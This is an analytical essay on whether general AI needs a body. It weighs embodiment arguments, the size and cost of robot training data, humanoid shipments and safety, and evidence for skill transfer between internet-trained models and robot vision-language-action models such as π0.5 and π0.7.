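McNulty's article describes a paper in *Neuron* by Akila Kadambi and colleagues at the University of Southern California, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google DeepMind. They think AI lacks "internal embodiment", the constant exchange of signals by which a brain keeps its body stable. When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, people process the sentence, but they also work out what the guest wants, locate their own body in the room and plan a reach. Kadambi and colleagues argue that without internal signals, AI reasons worse about space, action and other people.

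The salt example combines several abilities. A chatbot can infer from text that the guest probably wants someone to pass the salt, but planning the reach is useful only to a system that can pass it. Kadambi and colleagues have better evidence from Antonio Damasio, a coauthor of the paper, who studied patients who could still reason logically but had lost access to certain bodily signals and made bad decisions in life. However, these patients' brains had developed to rely on those signals, so their bad decisions don't show that a machine built differently would need them.

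Kadambi and colleagues don't ask for a copy of the human body either, only for AI to have internal states that do a similar job. For example, AI could be made to account for uncertainty and limited resources, so that it looks for more information instead of making a confident guess. Software might be able to do this without a robot.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, come closer to saying that a body is necessary. They say that achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories require embodiment, as well as language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They attribute chatbots' current limits to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. But they are judging by the greatest work people have done, a higher standard than most jobs require. Models have also become much better at research-level mathematics since the paper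 was published, without acquiring bodies, although mathematics depends less on physical experience than any other science does.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) discusses symbol grounding and embodiment among 23 proposed requirements for general intelligence. Bakshi argues that larger models and more data cannot produce AGI by themselves, and that embodied grounding provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. But he finds that the stronger claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence".

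Bakshi works at a law firm, and his paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiments, so it shouldn't settle the matter. Yet even he, who strongly doubts the internet route, thinks the strong claim lacks evidence. His moderate claim compares a body only with language, not with video or digital practice.

### What images restore and what still needs action

Xu and colleagues compared each text-only model with a later model, also trained on images, from the same company. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less each model agreed with people than two people agreed with each other. A negative number means the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

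| Rating scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Hand and arm movement | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Torso movement | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 caught up with people on both sight and touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. In general, its correlation with human ratings improved most on qualities that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini.

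The comparison cannot isolate the effect of images, because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. GPT-4 improved greatly on taste, which photographs hardly convey, while Gemini did badly on most of the bodily scales despite training on images and video. The hand results are still encouraging for the internet route, because they suggest that a model without hands can learn which things people handle. This favours the explanation that movement is hard to learn mainly because people write little about it.

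Harnad doesn't think images solve his problem. As Bakshi reports, he argued in 2024 that a model trained on pictures has only exchanged its Chinese–Chinese dictionary for a Chinese–image one, because the pictures reach it as more encoded data. But brains also receive images as encoded signals from the eyes. A photograph of a horse has its shape because the horse stood in front of the camera, whereas the word "horse" would look the same if horses had six legs. The Chinese–Chinese dictionary lacked that physical link. A photograph still shows only one moment, which the photographer chose.

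Video adds motion, but no recording can supply facts that vary from object to object and aren't visible. A person can't tell how heavy a closed suitcase is by looking at it, however many suitcases they have lifted, and neither could a robot with years of experience. Both would have to pull on the handle. Physical contact is also needed to find out how much friction there is under a particular ladder, or how tightly a lid is screwed on.

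A system without a body could learn in advance how to pull an object by its handle, starting gently, stopping if the handle creaks, and pulling harder as the weight becomes clear. Text describes this routine and video shows most of it, but data on the forces in the hand has to come from a body, a touch sensor or an accurate simulator.

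## How much experience robots can gather, and how fast

People call the robot route slow mainly because very little data exists on the forces in a hand. Robot developers have to create most of their data instead of finding it online. The delay could be short if many robots work at once, or if people can collect the data without robots.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. His *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) compared the data used to train large vision-language models with the data available to robots. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the words and images that such a model trains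 on. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported at the time came to about one year, and a group of people and robots had needed almost that long to collect it. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

A rough check gives a similar answer. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 11 trillion words, if a token is three-quarters of a word. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to read them.

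Goldberg accepts that more data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and asks when, but he doesn't expect it to take 100,000 years. That figure would be a forecast only if data collection never sped up and a robot needed as many hours of movement as a language model needs of reading. Collection has already sped up a great deal. How much movement a robot needs is harder to judge, but a robot that starts from an internet-trained model doesn't have to repeat the 100,000 years of reading that went into it.

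### Where robot data comes from

During teleoperation, software records the camera images and the position of every motor while the operator performs a task such as folding a towel. Goldberg compares teleoperation to puppetry. The recordings are valuable because they match the camera images to the robot's exact movements. They are also expensive, since every hour of recording requires a robot and a skilled, patient operator. Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) describes workers in exoskeletons who repeat simple movements hundreds of times a day.

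Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. At an illustrative wage of 20 dollars an hour, that much teleoperation would cost 17.5 billion dollars in wages alone. Tesla expected to invest over 25 billion dollars in 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), but that money also had to pay for its cars and computers.

Spending more money wouldn't fix the quality of the recordings. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's observation that operators can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close the hand, and seem to place things only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. This is good enough for folding towels, which may be why company videos so often show robots doing it.

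Sensors worn by workers can collect data without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the "data hands" used by Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images while people do manual tasks. ACE Robotics, a Chinese start-up, fits lightweight sensors to people on working production lines. The factory already pays for the labour, so the extra cost is mostly equipment and data processing. The workers also move at normal speed, whereas teleoperated robots tend to move slowly.

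Egocentric video, recorded by a camera that a person wears at work, is cheaper still. According to Brooks, Tesla has given workers helmets and backpacks with five cameras, and the humanoid maker Figure plans to teach its robots new skills from first-person video of people. Several cameras can show where the fingers are, but not how hard they press. Ordinary online video is less useful because software struggles to recover exact three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's figures, which would fill a third of the gap if robots could learn as much from each hour of it as from an hour of their own recordings.

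Simulation needs only computers, and Goldberg says that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically rough surfaces, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A newer method uses a video-generating model to turn a few real demonstrations into many artificial ones. NVIDIA's *R²D²* claims that this let the company develop its robot model GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours instead of spending months collecting data by hand. Like other generated worlds, the artificial demonstrations can get the physics wrong.

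The last source is robots that learn on the job. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding arm does almost the same thing all day. Goldberg wants companies to start with jobs in which the objects vary but the task doesn't, such as sorting packages. To make the robots reliable enough to sell, he would combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", his term for control methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test part by part. Customers then pay for the data collection. Goldberg is a founder of Ambi, whose machines sort packages. When one drops a package, which happens a few times an hour, a person helps out. The company has used the data to move from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg stands to gain from this approach, but it is the only one of the five sources for which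 more data doesn't mean more expense.

### How much data exists

Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, told Reuters in August 2026 that the whole industry had accumulated roughly 100,000 hours of experience, which he considered far too little. But nine months earlier, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist had claimed that it alone had 270,000 hours and was adding over 10,000 a week. By April 2026 it claimed more than half a million.

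| Collection | Hours | Years | What the hours record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set, according to Goldberg (2025) | about 9,000 | 1 | Robots that people steered |
| Whole industry, according to ACE (2026) | 100,000 | 11 | Not defined |
| Ambi, over four years | 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting packages |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | Handling tasks in homes and workplaces |
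| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | People wearing devices |
| Goldberg's target | 876 million | 100,000 | Reading and viewing |

Wang may have been counting only recordings made with robots, which would exclude most or all of Generalist's data. Generalist mentioned both "data collection devices and robots" in its first announcement, but when it introduced its next model, GEN-1, it said that it had pretrained both models without any robot data. The largest collection in the table is therefore a record of people at work. Both companies want investors to believe in their way of collecting data, and Wang's low figure makes ACE's plan look more impressive.

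ACE expects to gather tens of millions of hours within two years. It could gather 20 million in that time if 5,000 people each wore sensors for 2,000 working hours a year. At the same rate per person, 438,000 people could gather 876 million hours in one year. Gathering that many at the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported would take almost 1,700 years.

Such hours are worth counting only if a robot can learn from them. Generalist compared three versions of its system on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. With no pretraining, the system succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average. The pretrained GEN-0 succeeded 64 per cent of the time, and GEN-1 99 per cent, after about one hour of robot data for each task. The jump from 19 to 64 per cent is the clearest evidence that recordings of people can replace some robot practice. The further rise to 99 per cent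 came from better algorithms as well as more data. Generalist ran and reported the tests itself, and says GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 per cent on every task it has tried.

Generalist also found that the error in predicting the next movement falls with the amount of pretraining data D according to

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants fitted for each task. If α were 0.1, another invented figure, ten times as much data would cut the error by only 21 per cent, and going from half a million hours to 876 million would roughly halve it. A curve like this has no point at which the data gap closes. Some jobs may need far less than 100,000 years of experience, and others may need more than anyone will ever collect.

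### How many robots would close the gap

Suppose all the data has to come from robots anyway. A robot that works 16 hours a day for 300 days collects 4,800 hours a year, so a fleet of N robots needs

years = 876,000,000 / (4,800 × N)

A fleet of 10,000 robots would gather 48 million hours a year and take about 18 years. A fleet of 20,000, the upper end of Tesla's plan for its Optimus Academy, would take nine years. About 182,500 robots would take one year.

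A fleet that started at 10,000 robots and doubled every year would pass 876 million hours early in its fifth year. At its target rate of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would build 182,500 in just over nine weeks. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk is aiming for that rate by the end of 2027, though he has also said it could take longer.

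A working day of 16 hours is optimistic for present machines. In the best-documented factory trial, Figure's previous model, Figure 02, worked for eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It ran for just over 1,250 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. That is about 1,360 hours a year, even if a single robot did all the work. At that pace, 10,000 robots would need 64 years to close the gap, and closing it in one year would require over 640,000 robots.

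Centrum.cz also cites a study that puts the price of a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, very roughly 100,000 to 230,000 dollars. At that price, a fleet of 182,500 would cost between 18 and 42 billion dollars, not counting repairs. A company could recover some of this by selling the robots' work, but only if the robots can do useful work.

### Why hours are a poor unit

The calculations above treat all hours of experience as equally useful, but a robot that repeats one task learns little more from it, however long it does so. In Spartanburg, the robot loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal, about one every 50 seconds, and did nothing else. Its thousandth hour could have taught it very little that it hadn't learned by its hundredth.

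Measuring the data in bytes instead of hours can reverse the gap. In hours, Goldberg's target is about 1,750 times larger than Generalist's collection of April 2026. But Generalist said its earlier collection involved dozens of petabytes, which is hundreds of times more than the roughly 100 terabytes (0.1 petabytes) that LeCun estimates for the text behind a competitive language model. Bytes overstate what video can teach, however, as they did in LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old.

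The same arithmetic that measures a language model's mistakes can show why failures are more informative than successes. Ambi's machines sort about 500 packages an hour, going by Goldberg's totals. Suppose they drop five, and a model has learned to give every package a 1 per cent chance of falling. Each success then carries log2(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits of information, and each drop carries log2(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. In one hour the 495 successes supply about 7 bits and the five drops supply 33. The drops are only 1 per cent of the packages, but they provide more than four-fifths of what the model can learn about whether a grip will hold.

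This counts only the outcome of each attempt and leaves out everything else on the video. A drop also teaches the model nothing about packages if the cause was a worn motor. Still, a data set of only perfect demonstrations lacks the most informative moments, including recoveries from mistakes. Robots on the job have an advantage because they make mistakes in the conditions developers care about, and a person who steps in shows what the robot should have done.

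Variety would be a better measure of robots' experience than hours. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a data set with over a million recordings but only 217 tasks, or about 4,600 recordings per task. Generalist says that quality and diversity matter more than volume. This is plausible, but its published results are weak support, because they compare eight data sets whose prediction errors differ by less than 5 per cent and don't give the size of each set. AgiBot, the Chinese company that makes the most humanoids, has proposed a unit called the "Worken", short for effective work token, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. The unit is meant to measure what robots accomplish, so a robot could score highly without encountering anything new.

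### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects three conflicting counts, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) adds one from the research firm IDC. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports the highest count, which comes from Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body.

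| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000 from Chinese companies |
| Zhang Feng's industry body (China) | over 40,000 from China |

The three research firms roughly agree on how many humanoids were shipped. The two Chinese bodies, which exist to promote the industry, give much higher numbers, but they may be defining humanoids more broadly. By any of these counts, shipments were several times higher than a year earlier, and most of the robots were Chinese.

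AgiBot led with 8,400 robots according to Smart Analytics, or over 8,600 according to IDC. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives the company's own figure as 9,700, and reports its claim to have built 20,000 in total by September. Unitree, its main Chinese rival, shipped about 5,900, according to Smart Analytics, cited in An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*.

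The American companies are far behind. Figure claims to have delivered over 350 of its latest model, Figure 03, though that count may include robots it kept for its own use. It also claims to have raised production from one a day to one an hour. Koetsier, in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, estimated that Figure shipped about 150 robots in all of 2025. Tesla has not published a total. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relayed a report in September that Tesla was building several hundred a week, that the robots' hands kept breaking, and that their AI could not handle tasks beyond its training. At 300 a week, Tesla would need about eight months to build 10,000 robots for its academy. Lambert reports that outside customers will have to wait until about the end of 2027.

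If 25,000 robots each worked 4,800 hours a year and recorded varied tasks, they would close Goldberg's gap in about seven years, but few of them do anything like this. Smart Analytics found that more than 70 per cent of shipments now go to industrial and commercial customers, up from about half the year before, but An ninh Thủ đô reports that the number of robots doing economically valuable work is still fairly small. Commercial customers include theme parks, such as one in Zhuhai where an AgiBot robot demonstrates the tea ceremony. Global Times also lists research and education among the main uses. A robot in a university laboratory may produce excellent data, but the manufacturer gets it only if the university agrees to share it.

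Humanoids do useful work mostly in trials. After the sheet-metal job, BMW began testing Figure 03 on more complex logistics tasks in June 2026, according to Caradisiac's *Terminator inspire la fin de Figure 02 après 30 000 BMW X3*. The robot moves components from containers to trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, who oversees logistics at BMW, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans" but improving quickly, according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*. Renault wants ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. ACE is putting its software into humanoids in unstaffed shops, hotels and delivery warehouses, and plans to be in at least 1,000 shops within a year. Centrum.cz notes that nobody has yet publicly shown that a humanoid on a production line pays for itself.

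Figure has also streamed its robots sorting parcels for about 200 hours. Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü* reports that they handled 249,560 parcels in shifts of three or four hours, swapping places to recharge. This is good evidence of endurance, but Figure chose the task and ran the demonstration, and no customer depended on the result.

Politics may also prevent robot fleets from pooling their data. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and their components on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô. China, which has most of the robots, may therefore collect little data from American homes and factories.

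### Brooks on touch

Brooks doubts that more hours of the same kind of data would help. He has built robots for decades, including humanoids at MIT and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. He argues that learning from huge data sets succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Cameras preserve the layout of a scene, and writing had turned language into symbols thousands of years before computers. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

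People depend on touch more than they notice. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish neuroscientist. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes about four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks concludes that video alone can't teach a robot dexterity, and that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use.

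One reader replied that critics of language models had also said the data was the wrong kind, and had been mistaken, but noted that the internet has no comparable store of data on dexterity. Another cited Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she moves very differently from other people, and that someone without touch can't reach into a bag and find the right object by feel, which factory workers do all the time. A third reader suggested that other sensors might replace touch. Brooks didn't object, since his criticism is of training on ordinary video alone.

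Manufacturers have begun to add touch sensors to robot hands. Figure 03, which came out shortly after Brooks's essay, has fingertip sensors that detect a force of 3 grams. City News Service reports that AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has launched a hand with touch sensing over its entire surface. Existing videos still lack touch data, so if Brooks is right, robots or instrumented gloves will have to supply it, however much video there is.

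GEN-1 is the strongest counterexample so far. It packs phones and folds boxes reliably after pretraining on data from simple pincers, which capture far less than a human hand feels. Brooks could answer that these are repeated tasks, each practised on a robot for an hour, and that videos of a robot hand doing one thing well have always been easy to find. As a test, he prefers Holson's list of chores that any eight-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. His argument would be seriously weakened if a model trained mostly on video or pincer data could do most of that list with only a few minutes' practice on each chore.

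### Safety near people

The robot route also requires people to be close to the robots, but Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking humanoid. Most humanoids are stiff, without the springy tendons that store and release energy as people walk, and they stay upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble. When a correction fails, the legs still carry the energy from the motors and can swing into whatever is nearby.

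Small humanoids seem safe enough, but larger ones are more dangerous. Doubling every length in a robot multiplies its volume and mass by eight, so moving its limbs at the same speed takes eight times the energy. If it falls, its weight also starts twice as high, so it hits the ground with sixteen times the energy. Brooks expects that regulators won't certify larger humanoids to share a space with people until someone designs a better way for them to walk.

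A commenter who wrote as one of the makers of Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, replied that motors can now imitate the give of a spring. He said the industry was extending its safety standards to humanoids, and conservatively estimated that a robot able to work beside people outside an enclosure was 24 months away. Until then, he said, factories could keep the robot in a separate work area, as they usually do. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, told him not to expect it soon.

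Separate work areas are fine for moving boxes, and a robot inside one can collect as many hours of handling as any other, but it has no people around it to learn from. Learning from people is the experience that sets the humanoid route apart from its cheaper rivals, and today's robots are least able to gather it. A heavy wheeled base is less likely to topple onto someone when the power fails, and Brooks expects most robots that work among people to end up on wheels, though he thinks companies will still call them humanoids.

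## Whether skill carries over between internet models and robots

Robots could manage with far less experience of their own if internet-trained models already contained much of what they need. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Transfer could also run from robots to internet models. If it runs only from the internet to robots, robotics is one more application of the internet route. The strong form of the robot route requires that experience in a body make a model better at reasoning in general, including at desk work such as designing kitchens.

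### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) from a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. They attach a smaller network that produces movements, then train the combined model on recordings of robots, usually steered by people. For each moment in a recording, the model must reproduce the robot's next movement from the instruction and the camera images.

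*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms, each ending in a two-finger gripper. Suppose the robot is in a kitchen it has never been in before, and someone tells it to "place the dishes in the sink".

The model takes in pictures from the robot's four cameras, the command, and the current position of every joint, written out as text. It first outputs a short text description of the next step, such as "pick up the cup". The smaller network, called the action expert, then uses the larger model's internal activations to produce a short sequence of movements. Each instant of movement is a list of 18 or 19 numbers that set the joints of both arms, the grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheels. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these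 targets 50 times a second. The cameras then take new pictures and the process repeats. Once the cup is in the gripper, the text might change to "put the cup in the sink".

The model therefore splits the problem into two probabilities:

P(movement, step | pictures, command) = P(step | pictures, command) × P(movement | pictures, step)

In a made-up example, if the model chose the right step 90 per cent of the time and then moved correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would get both right 72 per cent of the time. Web data should help mostly with choosing the step, because the internet contains a lot about what counts as a dish and where dirty dishes go. It contains much less about how to close a gripper on a wet handle, so the model has to learn that from robot data.

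The action expert doesn't simply predict the average of the movements in its training data. If some operators reached round a jug on the left and others on the right, the average would hit the jug. Instead, developers use a method called flow matching. During training, software blends a recorded movement a with random numbers ω,

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns the difference between the random numbers and the real movement. Suppose one number in the recording is 4 centimetres and the random number is −2. Halfway between them, at τ = 0.5, the network receives 1 and has to work out that the full journey from noise to movement is 6. To move the robot, the network starts from random numbers alone and covers the distance in ten small steps. Different random numbers can lead it round different sides of the jug.

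### From the internet to robots

Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the basic method in 2023, without a separate action expert. Its developers divided each part of a movement into a fixed set of values and gave each value its own token, so that a vision-language model could output movements the way it outputs words. They also kept web data in the training, and the robots coped better with objects and backgrounds missing from the robot recordings. The main drawback was speed. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that produce movements one token at a time typically make fewer than two predictions a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

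π0.5 is better evidence of transfer, because its developers tested it in real homes and removed parts of its training data to see what each part contributed. The model had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. During the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of its examples came from elsewhere, including the web, robot arms fixed to tables, and laboratory robots of other designs.

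Black and colleagues tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Most jobs took two to five minutes, and the robots tried each one ten times. The score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so moving half the dishes would score about 50. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently but struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

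In tests in mock homes, a robot model generally performed better as the number of homes in its training data rose from 3 to 104. With 104, it did about as well as a model that had trained in the test homes. Both models did much worse when data from other sources, including other robots working elsewhere, was left out of their training.

#### Results with the web data removed

When Black and colleagues left out the web data, overall performance on the household jobs did not change significantly, but it became much worse when they left out the data from other kinds of robot. At first sight, this suggests that robots learn mostly from other robots and very little from the internet.

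The web data did matter in two narrower tests. Without it, the robot was worse at picking out kinds of objects missing from its robot recordings. For example, a robot that has seen thousands of cups may still need web data to recognize a colander. Without web data, the model was also significantly worse at choosing the next step. Both results fit the split between choosing a step and carrying it out.

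The experiment also understates what internet data contributes. The version "without web data" started from a vision-language model already trained on web data, and the researchers removed only the web data they had mixed in later. To measure the whole contribution, they would have to train a copy from random parameters on the same robot recordings.

Driess and colleagues froze the internet-trained part of a VLA, so that only the new action expert could learn from robots. The resulting model scored 0 per cent at folding shirts and at putting items in a drawer. Anything the vision-language model had learned about shirts was not in a form that could guide an arm. V-JEPA 2 also used a frozen network, but one trained on video, and with a different planning method it was good enough for simple pick-and-place tasks. Video may therefore supply some of what captioned pictures lack.

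Using an internet model only as a planner did not work well either. When GPT-4 chose the steps for π0.5's robot from a list of common ones, the robot did worse than with any other planner in the comparison. The robot did better when the full π0.5 model chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them. However, GPT-4 was already an old model, and GPT-6 Astra's results in simulation suggest that newer general models need less adaptation to robots.

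#### π0.7 and new combinations of skills

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model with about 5 billion parameters, 4 billion of them from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3. It also draws on internet data through a separate image generator, trained on web pictures and video. The generator produces a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the fridge door open and the gripper on its handle. The picture shows where to hold the door, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out.

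The researchers tested π0.7 on 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and it followed instructions far more reliably than π0.5. They also tested it on moving food from the microwave to the fridge, when its training data only showed robots doing the reverse. Earlier models struggled with this task, and π0.7 managed it only with the help of the generated pictures. This is fairly direct evidence that knowledge from the web influenced the robot's movements.

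In the most impressive test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. Most of the folding data came from small, light arms, and none came from a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had steered robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. Operators of the small arms had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 switched to gripping it from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

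This was transfer between robots. If data collected on a cheap tabletop arm works on an expensive robot, developers may be able to train humanoids without collecting the data on humanoids, which would make the robot route cheaper. However, the two robots were fairly similar, since both had two arms with simple grippers.

Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It is hard to say how new those tasks were. In the best-known demonstration, a robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5 per cent of the time without guidance and 95 per cent when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings of its own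 in which a robot closed an air fryer. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a very similar task in a public data set that was also used for training, where a video shows a different robot opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they used too much data to be sure which tasks are really new, but they can reasonably reply that they set out to show that the model can recombine familiar pieces. In a controlled test that supports them, they trained one copy of the model without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. The first copy did much worse than the second on unfamiliar tasks, even though both had the same amount of robot data.

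The spoken guidance was also useful as training data. The researchers recorded the instructions people gave and trained a planner on them, without anyone having to steer an arm. The robot then did the jobs by itself about as well as it had with a person's help. This is one of the clearest cases of language replacing robot recordings, though it works only if the robot can already carry out each step.

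New customers still have to supply some data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced an online service in October that lets companies upload recordings from their own robots and fine-tune the latest models. The company says these models need less data than earlier ones to learn a new job, but its business depends on adapting them to each job.

#### Gemini Robotics 2

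Google's latest system divides the work between two models. An "embodied reasoning" model plans the task and sends the plan to a VLA, which turns it into motor commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). Google DeepMind claims that the system can automate chores with hundreds of steps and let several robots work together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) stresses that a robot must make decisions as fast as its surroundings change, as well as reason accurately about space. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* lists a lightweight VLA that runs on the robot itself, which should reduce the delay.

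Physical Intelligence's robots use simple grippers, while Google's can have hands. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026), the VLA can control a five-fingered hand on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. The hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and Astra did worst with dexterous hands. But this is the company's description of what its system can do, and it gives little indication of how often a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar home.

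### From human video to robots

Far more recordings exist of human movement than of robot movement. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a VLA could learn directly from recordings of people. Workers wore a camera on their heads and small cameras on their wrists while they repeated four household tasks, for 14 hours in total. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted them into the movement of an imaginary gripper, so the model could treat a person as another kind of robot. The software could not reliably detect whether a hand was open or closed, so the model had to learn when to grip from robot data alone.

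The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of π0.5 on only robot recordings of similar tasks and another on an equal mixture of robot and human recordings. Each test included something that only the human recordings showed.

| Task | What was new to the robot | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
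| Clearing a table | Kitchen tools and other objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | The idea of sorting | 57% | 78% |

The robots could already place eggs in cartons, but without the human video they chose the carton at random, and with it they learned which carton to use. Kareer and colleagues also found that the video improved the robots' movements as well as their choice of steps.

However, the human video helped only models that had already trained on varied robot data. It brought no benefit with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. The benefit was large at three-quarters of the variety or more, and data from additional kinds of robot increased it further. The model's internal activations for human and robot recordings were separate after little robot training but overlapped after varied robot training.

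This could encourage supporters of the robot route, because it suggests that without enough robot data, a company may be unable to use even a million hours of video of people. How much robot data is needed may depend on the method, though. By Generalist's account, GEN-1 needed none in pretraining, perhaps because its workers used pincers that resemble a robot's gripper, which removed much of the difference that Kareer's model had to learn to ignore.

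The experiment also does not show that robots can learn from YouTube, because the workers repeated each task on purpose and kept their hands in view, and someone labelled every step. Kareer and colleagues leave learning from people going about their day to future work. On three tasks, they compared human recordings with the same amount of data from the target robot. The human recordings were nearly as useful for two of the tasks, but much less useful for the third, clearing a table.

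### From robots to internet models

Evidence for transfer in the other direction starts with PaLM-E, a Google model from 2023. Its developers trained language models on a mixture of web data and robot data, and robots did better with the mixture than with robot data alone. But the training made the models worse at language. The smallest version lost most of its ability to generate text, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost only about 4 per cent. Greater size seemed to protect what the model already knew, but even the largest version did not get better at language.

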